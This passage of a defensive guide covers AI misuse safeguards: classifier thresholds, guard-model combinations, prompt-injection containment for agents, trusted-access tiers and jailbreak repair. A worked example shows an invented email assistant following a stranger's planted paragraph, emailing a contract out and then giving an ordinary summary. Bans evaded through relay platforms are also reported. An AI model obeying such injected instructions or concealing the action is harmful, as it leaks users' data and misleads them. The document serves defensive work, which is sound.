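Sharma and colleagues avoided estimating damage by first deciding how many refusals to accept. They allowed at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on a set of multi-turn conversations, with looser limits of 5% or 5 points on two harder sets. They then tried combinations of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and chose the pair that caught the most attacks within those limits. This method is practical and easy to explain to customers. However, the limits depend on what users will tolerate, so a more dangerous model gets stricter thresholds only if somebody decides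 to raise the limits on refusals.

### Claude Fable 5's safety margins

Anthropic decided to accept more false positives for Claude Fable 5. In a post published after the model returned from a suspension, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
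| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block it until there are better ways to limit access to trustworthy users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow much of it, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, installing patches, analysing logs, studying how malware works | Allow it, and treat any blocks as false positives |

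The safety margin is larger than for Anthropic's earlier models, and only requests that look very clearly safe avoid it. Anthropic acknowledges that everything in the second row is routine work for security professionals, but says legitimate and harmful cases differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation.

The line between the second and third rows also depends on what rival models can do. Once other widely available models can find a certain kind of flaw, helping a customer find it no longer gives an attacker much extra. The same request can therefore move from one row to another over time, so Anthropic will have to keep updating its rules and retraining its classifier.

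Anthropic was stricter about biology and launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. Blocked requests fell back to a less capable model. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a revision that reduced these fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing.

Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Retraining can do more than loosening the threshold, because the new classifier may learn to separate requests that the old one treated alike. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research. This doesn't show how many more harmful requests the classifier now misses, which an outsider would need to know to judge the revision. A reduction in fallbacks also doesn't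 directly measure a reduction in the false-positive rate, because some of the remaining fallbacks are intentional.

Patients, students and clinicians with everyday questions gained the most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Biologists blocked by the classifiers can object that Fable 5 could be especially valuable in medical research, yet the researchers who could use it best are unable to. Classifiers will always flag much of their work as suspicious. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

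Anthropic replies that Fable 5 could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon, and that skilled attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research. It cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes. It also says the alternative to a broad block was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months.

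This last argument defends the launch well. Blocked biologists were little worse off than they would have been under a delay, because they could use the weaker model either way, and everyone else got Fable 5 sooner. But the argument becomes less convincing the longer the block lasts. Anthropic's long-term answer is trusted access for verified researchers, which seems more promising for professional biology than further changes to the threshold.

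### What to do on a hit

Refusing is the simplest response when a classifier triggers, but it leaves an honest user without an answer and shows an attacker that the last attempt failed. Falling back to a second model still gives the honest user an answer, which makes a wide safety margin easier to tolerate. This is safe only if the second model can't provide the dangerous help either, so the developer should choose it by testing it in the relevant domain and keep safeguards on it.

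The system can also let the exchange continue and flag it for review. Flagging suits weak signals and harms that build up over many requests, but it is too slow where a single answer could do serious damage. Reviewing the flags also takes staff. If a reviewer can check 200 exchanges a day, the service with 10 million requests would need about 250 reviewers at a false-positive rate of 0.5%, or 25 at 0.05%.

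A developer can combine these responses with two thresholds. The system might block an exchange with a very high score and send one with a moderate score to a fallback, a second classifier or a reviewer. Each threshold needs its own test on harmless traffic.

The connection between the classifier and the rest of the product also needs testing. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, the classifier flagged one tester's harmful answers, but a programming error let up to 128 more tokens through after each flag, so the tester seemed to have found a universal jailbreak.

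### Combining layers

Developers without Anthropic's resources can build defences from existing guard models. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, studied which combinations are worth their overhead. They considered 19 attacks and 15 defences, chose five effective attacks, and tested combinations of input guards, prompt changes and output guards against them.

Adding a second guard usually helped. When screening outputs, Llama Guard alone reduced attack success by 67% and WildGuard alone by 71%. Using both reduced it by 84%, a little less than the roughly 90% expected if their misses were independent. Changing the prompt was a poor tradeoff, since the best version reduced attack success by only about 31% and lowered answer quality by about 14%.

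Luo and Han recommend three combinations, each for a different priority. They measured the reduction in attacks on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, then repeated the test on GPT-5.4-mini with a different set of harmful requests. The last column shows how many of 250 harmless requests each combination blocked on GPT-5.4-mini. These requests resemble harmful ones, so the combinations would block a smaller share of harmless requests in ordinary traffic.

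| Combination | Fewer successful attacks, older models | Loss of answer quality | Added delay | Fewer successful attacks, GPT-5.4-mini | Harmless lookalikes blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two small guards on the input | 87% | 9.6% | None | 90% | 1.2% |
| Two guards on the input and two on the output | 95% | 7.8% | 0.5 seconds | 92% | 8.0% |
| Two guards on the input, a changed prompt and three guards on the output | 97% | 9.2% | 2.2 seconds | 100% | 7.6% |

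The smallest combination provides most of the protection, and its models total about 7 billion parameters, compared with 43 billion for the largest. Moving from the second combination to the third improves protection on the older models by less than three percentage points and more than quadruples the delay. That could be worthwhile for a system where one successful attack would be very damaging, but a customer-service chatbot would probably do better with one of the first two.

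The two measures of burden rank the combinations differently. The smallest combination blocked the fewest harmless lookalikes but caused the largest loss of answer quality. Blocking fewer lookalikes matters more for a developer whose users often ask about sensitive subjects, while answer quality matters more for one with a general-purpose assistant.

Luo and Han tested only attacks that fit in a single message, and they chose those attacks for their success against undefended models. An attacker who knew about the guards might choose different ones. Attacks that develop over several turns could also do better, as they did against the trained defences that Xu and colleagues reviewed. Luo and Han also left out the strongest commercial models because attacks on them almost never worked in pilot runs, which left too little to measure. A developer of such a model can still use the study to choose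 which combinations to try, but will need stronger attacks to compare those combinations.

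## Limiting the damage when an agent reads hostile content

When a classifier misses an attack, an agent can do more damage than a chatbot because it can act by itself, whereas a person still has to act on a chatbot's bad answer. If the agent can read files, browse the web or send email, one missed attack can lead to a stolen document, and the account owner may not notice for weeks.

### From a harmless task to an unwanted action

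The invented office assistant can search a mailbox, open attachments and send email. An employee called Marta asks it to summarise her unread messages. One looks like a delivery notice from a supplier, but a stranger wrote it and included a paragraph asking any AI assistant that reads the message for the company's latest contract.

1. The assistant calls its mail tool, which returns the text of the unread messages.
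2. The system adds this text to the model's input, after the developer's instructions and Marta's request. The model receives all of it as one stream of tokens.
3. The model chooses its next steps. The stranger's paragraph reads like part of the job, so the model adds finding the contract and sending it.
4. The assistant finds the contract and emails it to the stranger. Both tools work as designed, and Marta's account has permission to use both.
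5. The assistant gives Marta an ordinary summary of her messages.

Marta gets what she asked for, so checking the final answer would reveal nothing. Similarly, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that filters could make a jailbroken agent's final response safe while its planning, memory or use of tools remained compromised.

The developer can make the model less likely to follow the stranger's paragraph (step 3). It can also make step 4 impossible, on the assumption that the model will sometimes follow the paragraph. The rest of this section calls the first approach resistance and the second containment.

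### Making the agent harder to fool

One way to help a model resist hostile content is to train it to rank its developer's and user's instructions above retrieved text, an approach called the instruction hierarchy. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes two other methods. Spotlighting labels or encodes outside text to make its origin more obvious to the model, and sandwich prompting repeats the user's task after the outside text. Both are easy to add to an existing product, but, like training, neither guarantees that the model will resist an attack.

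An injection detector is a classifier that scans incoming content for hidden instructions. Akinrele and Gowda (May 2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* that the best detector changed with the setting. They trained several detectors on about 700 prompts, then tested them on prompts from the same sources and on three collections from other sources. They also tested LLM Guard, a ready-made scanner, without retraining it. The table shows the share of attacks that four of the detectors caught while blocking 5% of harmless prompts.

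| Detector | Same sources as the training data | Harmful requests among ordinary ones | Injections among harmless prompts with suspicious wording | Standard injection benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies only | 62% | 28% | 54% | 15% |
| DeBERTa, a small language model | 94% | 52% | 60% | 29% |
| RoBERTa, another small model, with handwritten rules | 96% | 59% | 44% | 31% |
| LLM Guard | 27% | 21% | 0.3% | 33% |

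LLM Guard did best on the standard benchmark but caught almost nothing when the harmless prompts contained suspicious wording. DeBERTa's 60% is an average over three training runs whose results varied widely. Under a stricter limit that allowed only 1% of harmless prompts to be blocked, DeBERTa caught 74% of attacks from familiar sources but only 10% on the standard benchmark.

Detectors could do worse in real deployments because Akinrele and Gowda set the thresholds for these catch rates using each test set's own results, whereas a developer has to set one before knowing what attackers will send. They also warn that retrieved documents and tool outputs may differ a lot from the conversational prompts on which researchers usually test detectors. A company should therefore test a detector on its own mail, including messages from its security team, which may often discuss prompt injection.

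Safeguards around the model can still greatly reduce the success rate of attacks. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser agent in 2025, an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment succeeded with 8.0% of attacks on the model alone. Anthropic's older safeguards lowered this only to 7.6%, but its improved ones lowered it to 1.4%.

### Giving the agent less to misuse

Containment starts with least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its current task needs. To summarise Marta's messages, the assistant needs access to her unread mail for a minute or two, but it doesn't need permission to search old mail or send anything. Without those permissions, the theft fails at step 4, whatever the model does at step 3.

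OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a bug. The code repository contains text instructing the agent to install an unapproved package and turn off a security test. The agent may propose these changes, but the repository's rules block them, and the agent has no permission to merge its work. OpenAI recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For example, a payment system should enforce the payment limit, because an instruction in the prompt is a weak defence.

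Permissions that look reasonable one at a time can be dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both read sensitive data and send messages outside the company could leak that data. An update may also add a write function to a read-only connector, so OpenAI advises keeping new functions switched off until the responsible person has reviewed them.

Network access needs its own limits because an agent without an email tool can still leak data by putting it in a web address that it then visits. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) suggests that a travel assistant should open only addresses returned by trusted sources, not ones it constructed itself. For the email assistant, the simplest setting is to allow connections only to the mail server.

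The Rule of Two itself is a quick test of a design. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An email assistant can read messages from untrusted senders, access private data and send email. Meta describes three fixes, each of which restricts one of these abilities. The assistant could read only messages from trusted senders. It could work without private data, which might suit a test environment but not a real mailbox. Or it could send email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent that needs all three abilities in one session should not run unsupervised.

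An agent can sometimes switch between permitted combinations. For example, it might research a question on the open web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files. The order matters because any hostile text it picked up on the web is still in its context and could otherwise cause it to send the contents of those files out.

The rule is easy to apply in a design meeting, and it covers the worst leaks. It does little for the CV-scoring system that an applicant fools with hidden text, which could recommend the wrong person even if it had no tools, because the harm comes from its answer. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's response. For hiring, lending or medical advice, the developer also needs a system that resists such attacks and a person who reviews the decision using the original documents.

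Tight permissions also limit an agent that goes beyond its task without any attacker, as several did in 2026.

### Separating the planner from the reader

A developer can also design the agent so that hostile text never reaches the part that chooses actions. Willison (2025), in *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security*, mentions a June 2025 paper on such designs, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*.

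In the most restrictive pattern, the model picks one action from a fixed list and never receives the result. This works for a support bot that sends customers to the right form. Another pattern makes the agent write its whole plan before it reads anything from outside, so a web page can't add a step. An agent can also process each document in a separate model call that can return only a fixed type of answer, such as yes or no, which makes it very hard for instructions hidden in the document to reach the agent. All three patterns make the agent somewhat less flexible.

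Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, in which a privileged model takes trusted instructions and chooses the actions, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, implements this pattern in working software. Suppose Marta asks an assistant to find the notes from Monday's meeting and send a summary to her colleague Daniel.

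The privileged model receives Marta's request and descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to Daniel. An interpreter runs the program and stores the notes in a variable that the privileged model can't read. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns a summary. The interpreter records where every value came from and checks each tool call against the company's policies before running it. If hostile text in the notes changes the recipient's address, a policy can block the message because the address came from an untrusted source. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) uses a similar example.

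Hostile text in the notes can't add a new action, because the program is written before the notes are read. It can still make the summary false. If the program contains a choice, such as "if the notes mention a deadline, create a reminder", the text can also influence which branch runs.

#### What CaMeL costs

*SecureClaw* (2026) compared CaMeL with two other defences on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with planted injections. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while the SecureClaw system completed 59. Under attack, CaMeL completed 195 of the 629 tasks and the SecureClaw system completed 356.

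*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent, which is hard to reconcile with 29 out of 97. SecureClaw's developers ran the comparison themselves and had to adapt CaMeL's published code, which may explain part of the gap. The drop in performance also depends on the model. On a set of 112 industrial tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models are better at writing a program for data they haven't seen, but they still need to know its format, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added a full description of every tool's output.

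CaMeL will probably still block some legitimate tasks, however good the models get. If Marta asks the assistant to do whatever her manager's email says, she wants the email to determine the assistant's actions, which CaMeL is designed to prevent.

Agents that control a computer through its screen are harder to defend. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the same separation to them, and the defended agents used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. Adding a check in which two models examine the page raised this to 6.57 times. The check still could not reliably distinguish fake cookie banners from real ones without blocking useful work, and it missed an attack that altered the screen's pixels.

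#### When agents give each other instructions

CaMeL protects one agent, but many products now use several. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, in which a coordinator asked one agent to query a database and another to send messages. All three ran CaMeL, but an instruction planted in the database still caused a leak. The coordinator treated the database text as untrusted but included it in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user.

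The remedy is to give agents separate channels for instructions and data, and to have the interpreter reject any instruction that contains text from a tool. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, running 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the two channels. In the industrial tasks, the extra channel reduced the completion rate by another 3.2 percentage points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

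These results come from static attacks. Vaughan (2026) reports a warning from Narisetty and colleagues that researchers validated CaMeL and similar designs on AgentDojo's fixed set of attacks. The same kind of testing had made twelve model-level defences look strong until adaptive attacks broke them more than 90% of the time. CaMeL has a better chance of withstanding adaptive attacks because its main protection comes from the program's structure rather than a model's judgement. An adaptive attacker would look for a badly written policy, a bug in the interpreter, or a gap like the one between the agents.

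### Permissions for the email assistant

The table shows a configuration for the invented assistant. Its developer has added a quarantined reader for messages and attachments, and either the mail server or the interpreter enforces each limit. All the numbers are invented.

| Tool | Permission | When a person must confirm | What the setting stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and search mail | Only messages that the user's request covers. Legal and personnel folders are off limits. Access ends with the task. | Before a search wider than the request | A planted instruction that collects old contracts or passwords |
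| Open attachments | The quarantined reader extracts the text. It has no tools and can't run code in the file. | Never | Hidden instructions in a document that trigger an action; malicious files |
| Write drafts | Allowed, in plain text without links to outside images | Never | Leaks through an image address that loads when somebody opens the draft |
| Send to colleagues | Only to people the user named, with attachments the user chose | If the recipient or attachment came from a message | Forwarding to a colleague whom the attacker has chosen; hostile text that spreads between assistants |
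| Send outside the company | One message at a time, to at most five addresses | Always | Theft of mail and files; phishing in the user's name |
| Delete mail | Moves up to 20 messages to a folder that keeps them for 30 days | Above 20 messages | Destruction of records or of evidence of an attack |
| Change the calendar | Can create and move the user's own events | Before inviting anyone outside the company or cancelling a meeting | Leaks through the text of an invitation; disruption |
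| Change forwarding rules, passwords or account settings | None | Not available, even with confirmation | Lasting access to the mailbox after one successful attack |
| Visit web pages | None | Not available; the user can open links in a browser | Leaks through web addresses; further instructions from hostile sites |
| Save to memory | Only preferences that the user typed | Before each new entry | An instruction that persists and affects later tasks |

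Replies to people outside the company need confirmation, even though they seem safer than messages to new addresses. The sender may be the attacker, and a helpful reply could contain what the attacker wants. Messages from colleagues are also untrusted, because an employee may have pasted in text from elsewhere or lost control of an account.

Even with this setup, a hostile message can distort a summary, and a user who trusts the summary may pay a false invoice. The summary should link to the original messages and show who sent each one. An attacker may also leak a little information through a reply that looks normal. The configuration should greatly reduce the damage from a successful injection, but the developer still has to test this by attacking the finished assistant.

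### When people approve by habit

The arrangement for outgoing mail works only if someone reads each message before pressing "approve". Meta notes that a design that follows its rule can still fail, for example through a user "blindly confirming" a warning.

The specification allows a confirmation request in at most one task in ten. An employee who gives the assistant 50 tasks a day could therefore see five requests a day, or more than 1,000 in a working year. If the first attack comes after a year, that employee will have been right to approve every earlier request and will probably give the next one little attention. A salesperson who writes to customers all day would see far more requests, and the assistant would exceed the limit.

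Adding more confirmations can therefore make the system less safe. The developer should use them for actions that are hard to undo and handle the rest with fixed limits. For the sales team, the company could let the assistant send a message without confirmation if it is plain text with no attachments, goes to a customer on a list of existing customers, and draws only on that customer's own messages. This is looser than the table, but a salesperson who sees three requests a day is more likely to notice a strange one.

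OpenAI recommends that approval requests show the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. Marta learns almost nothing from "Allow the assistant to use email?", but "Send Contract_2026.pdf to an address you have never written to?" gives her a reason to stop. Ordinary software should write this text from the tool call, because a manipulated model could describe the action misleadingly. The assistant has already read the contract by the time Marta sees the request, so confirmation can't replace limits on what the assistant can read.

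A developer can test the confirmation screen by sending harmless fake attacks through it and counting how many people approve them. If half do, the screen stops about half of the attacks that reach it, and the developer should set the agent's permissions with that rate in mind.

Some companies want a second model to approve actions instead. OpenAI accepts such reviews as advice but says they should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. The reviewing model reads the proposed message too, so the same hostile text may fool both models.

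### How often attacks still succeed

Developers now publish injection rates in more detail than they did in 2025, but the tests vary too much for a simple ranking.

| Model | Test | Attempts or cases | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser tests | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | Average per attempt | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% |
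| GPT-5.5 | Multi-agent AgentDojo, without CaMeL | 949 prepared attacks | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Multi-agent AgentDojo, without CaMeL | 949 prepared attacks | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, without added safeguards | 1 attempt; 200 attempts | 17.8%; 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with added safeguards | 200 attempts | 57.1% |

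The Opus 5 results come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which also gives a rate of 5.5% after 15 attempts for the earlier Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the GPT-5.6 figures from an August update to the system card. VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card. The multi-agent results come from Peters-Gill and colleagues.

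A rate of 3.77% per attempt can't be compared directly with 2.0% after 15 attempts, because each attempt gives the attacker another chance. GPT-5.6 looks much weaker than Opus 5 once the number of attempts is taken into account, but OpenAI used its own automated attacker and environments, and Gray Swan used different ones. The zero rate for Opus 5 covers 129 scenarios, and a buyer should ask how many attempts the attackers had in each.

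The Opus 4.6 results are the best evidence that a model's resistance to attack depends on its environment. The model withstood 200 attempts in a coding environment but usually failed within 200 when it controlled a desktop. A company that read only the coding result could badly underestimate the risk of desktop use.

OpenAI also reports separate figures for direct attacks, which come from users, and indirect attacks, which are hidden in content the model reads. Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, so the average indirect attack was about 75 times as likely to succeed. A low failure rate on direct attacks is therefore weak evidence that an email assistant, which reads messages written by other people, is secure.

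### Should better models get wider permissions?

According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. David C takes a similar view. Past failures support this view, since many defences looked strong until they faced adaptive attacks. If they are right, a developer should assume that some attack will work and choose permissions that keep the damage tolerable.

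However, models have quickly become better at resisting these attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes an earlier Gray Swan test in which strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Opus 5's 2.0% after 15 attempts is far lower, even if the two tests differed. Containment also has drawbacks. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 prepared attacks without CaMeL, so on that benchmark the company would have completed fewer tasks with CaMeL and gained no measurable security. Restrictions that annoy employees may also push them towards tools with no controls.

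This is a good argument for loosening some permissions, especially for actions that are easy to reverse, such as filing messages or moving a user's own meetings. An occasional successful attack on these does little harm, and a misfiled message takes a minute to fix. The argument works badly for sending confidential files. If an attacker makes 15 attempts against each of 1,000 employees and succeeds against 2% of the employees, the company loses 20 contracts that it can't get back. The developer can let a better model do more of the reversible work without confirmation, but should keep firm limits on outgoing files until adaptive tests of the actual product show a much lower success rate.

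## Controlling access and preparing to repair failures

Some failures of the other defences will become apparent only after launch, so by launch day the developer needs a way to control who uses the system and record what they do with it, and people who can repair a safeguard quickly. These are hard to add during an incident. Without logs, the developer can't find out who else has used a newly reported jailbreak. If it has no reporting channel, it may first hear about a jailbreak on social media.

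### Limits and bans

Account controls make attacks slower and more expensive. Suppose an attacker's program triggers 10,000 blocks before it finds a working jailbreak, and the developer suspends any account for the rest of the day after 20 blocks. The attacker needs 500 days with one account, or one day with 500 accounts. Opening 500 accounts costs little if each needs only a throwaway email address, but is much harder if the developer asks every new user for a passport or a payment card.

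Honest users run into these limits too. Most blocked requests are harmless, and a biology student could reach 20 blocks in an afternoon. Anthropic tells users that a block doesn't by itself mean they have broken its rules. If it suspects a violation, it can warn the user or slow, limit, suspend or close the account. Starting with the milder measures makes sense while the evidence is weak.

A determined group can get around a ban. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes a case from May in which a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. An intermediary platform was bypassing Anthropic's regional restrictions and sending prompts that Claude rejected to models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned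 the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator returned using new identities and resellers.

Resellers are a particular problem because one business account may serve thousands of people. The developer can't limit or ban those people separately unless the reseller identifies them, so the contract should require the reseller to do so. The developer can also restrict a suspicious account instead of closing it. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reports that Anthropic limited suspicious accounts to older models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. A user who still gets some answers may be slower to open a new account than one who gets none.

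### One model for two groups of users

Safeguards strict enough for the general public also block many professionals. Anthropic therefore released one underlying model as Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. OpenAI also has a programme for vetted cybersecurity users.

Anthropic has continued this arrangement with version 5.1. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that Fable 5.1 and Anthropic's other general models block most cyber work. Security professionals can apply for fewer blocks and for access to Mythos 5.1. Since October 2026 the programme has had three tiers, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes in detail.

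| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Security teams protecting their own organisation's systems. Smaller security firms, open-source maintainers and individuals with a record of reporting flaws may also qualify. | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, finding and confirming vulnerabilities | Usually a few days |
| Red Team Access | Internal and government red teams, and security testing firms. Individuals can't currently apply. | Also penetration testing and simulated attacks on systems the user has permission to test. Deploying ransomware and testing high-risk safety systems remain blocked. | Up to a few weeks |
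| Specialized Access | A small group of organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight systems and interbank networks | The widest range of work, with the fewest blocks | Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government |

Anthropic tested the tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, ten challenges that involve planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations. The model made five attempts at each. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and 34 succeeded.

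These results also suggest that stealing a Red Team account would raise an attacker's success rate on this benchmark from 0% to 68%, while stealing a Defense account would raise it only to 8%. That difference is a good reason to have several tiers and to give each customer the lowest one that covers its work. Before applying, a security team would want to know how often Defense Access blocks ordinary defensive work, but these results provide little evidence about that.

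Biologists can apply to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic says gives life-science professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biology. Verification is harder in biology than in security, where a firm can show a contract with the owner of the system it wants to test. Proof of where a biologist works doesn't establish what they will do with the results. In the chikungunya case, the grant application described the researchers as civilians, although the work was linked to a military research institute. A developer should check the institution and the project as well as the person, and check again when the project changes.

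### Who gains and who pays

The gain for legitimate work can be large. Partners in Project Glasswing, an earlier scheme that Anthropic has merged into the cyber programme, used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026. Help Net Security reports that more than 33,000 of the vulnerabilities found through the project were critical or high severity. The figures come from Anthropic and don't show how many of these flaws a generally available model would have found. But even if such a model would have found nine in ten of the serious ones, the Mythos models would still have found more than 3,000 that it missed.

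Verified users give up some privacy because the cyber programme requires data retention so that Anthropic can look for misuse. A security team's prompts may describe flaws that its employer hasn't fixed yet, and anyone who stole those records could use them to attack the company. Anthropic planned to let eligible companies keep the data in cloud storage they control, starting in autumn 2026. Until then, organisations already approved to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 with no data retention could join the programme on the same terms. Not retaining data protects their secrets but makes it harder for Anthropic to investigate misuse of their accounts.

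Access is also unequal. An independent researcher can't get Red Team Access, however good their record. Glasswing's members moved to the top tier without a new review for the models they already used, while newcomers need a review that involves the US government. A power company in a country on bad terms with the US may doubt it would be approved, though its grid needs protection too. Everyone can still use the general models for code review, fixing known flaws and finding vulnerabilities in source code they own, which partly offsets the disadvantage.

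Attackers have reason to steal verified accounts, and a dishonest employee can misuse one without stealing it. For the higher tiers, the developer should require strong login security, a separate login for each person and a list of the systems each customer may test. With those precautions, trusted access in cybersecurity seems better than blocking all professionals or unblocking everyone. The case for trusted access is weaker in biology, where misuse of one account could do much more harm and a legitimate purpose is harder to check.

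### Reviewing traffic after launch

A slower review of stored traffic can compare many conversations, which a real-time classifier usually can't do. C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude* describes one of Anthropic's methods, hierarchical summarisation, which combines summaries of individual interactions to find large-scale harms such as influence operations. If a hundred accounts each ask for one political post, no single request looks unusual, but a summary of all of them might show that the posts repeat the same message in different voices.

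One person's requests can also form a pattern over time. Singh describes another case in which a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. The messages covered study planning, data analysis and writing, and many could have come from any laboratory. Classifiers had kept the researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models, so the researcher used weaker ones. A developer should therefore review traffic on its older models too.

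The developer should consider how long an attack takes when deciding how long to keep records. The specification for the invented chatbot assumes attackers who work for eight weeks. If the developer deletes everything after 30 days, almost half of the earlier exchanges will be gone by the time a reviewer notices a worrying request in the eighth week. Keeping all conversations for three months would solve this, but would expose more of honest users' private lives if the records leaked. A reasonable compromise is to keep everything for 30 days, and flagged exchanges and summaries for longer.

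For the hypothetical email assistant, reviewers should look for hostile content as well as hostile users. Signs include the same odd paragraph appearing in many mailboxes, or a tool call unrelated to the user's request. Once reviewers confirm an attack, they can search the records for the same text and warn other victims.

### From a report to a repaired classifier

Outside researchers find some failures before the developer does, so the developer needs a channel for reports and often a bounty (a payment for useful reports). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises advice from the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute. They say the developer should define what counts as a success, deal with the weaknesses it finds itself before opening the programme, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also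 warn that sorting and managing reports can take a lot of work.

Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak of the invented chatbot on a Monday morning. The numbers in this example are invented too.

1. A member of staff tries the jailbreak on the release version and gets harmful answers to 34 of the 40 confidential questions. The specification counts 30 or more as a universal jailbreak, so the team starts work immediately.
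2. The developer lowers the classifier's threshold that afternoon, so nearly all biology requests go to a weaker model. Students complain, but the team confirms that the jailbreak no longer gets useful answers.
3. Reviewers search the stored traffic for earlier uses of the technique and suspend two accounts.
4. The team uses a model to rewrite the attack in several thousand ways. It retrains the classifier on most of these versions and keeps the rest for testing.
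5. The new classifier catches 97% of the test versions, but it also blocks 11% of harmless biology questions, and the limit is 5%. It has learned to react to the attack's style.
6. The team adds harmless questions in the same style and retrains. The classifier now catches 96% of the attacks and blocks 4% of the harmless questions.
7. The team reruns its collection of old attacks, in case retraining has undone an earlier repair. It then releases the new classifier, restores normal service and asks the researcher to try again.

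The temporary block matters because the specification allows a published universal jailbreak to work for no more than three days in a row, and retraining could easily take longer. In 2025, Anthropic forecast that many repairs would take one to ten days and that deep ones would take longer. It took several weeks to revise Fable 5's biology classifier, although that revision was not a response to a jailbreak.

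These are a forecast and a single example, and neither commits Anthropic to a deadline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that developers set repair times unilaterally and do not guarantee that they will act on a report. Google has said that fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Google's view is more convincing for weaknesses in the model itself, which take longer to train away than weaknesses in a classifier.

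When an attack comes through an email, suspending the user's account would punish the victim, so the assistant's developer needs a switch that turns off outgoing mail for all customers while its team repairs the failure. The developer should test that switch before launch.

### Anthropic's severity scale

A team with twenty open reports has to decide which to deal with first. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with five levels, which are CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on scores on four axes:

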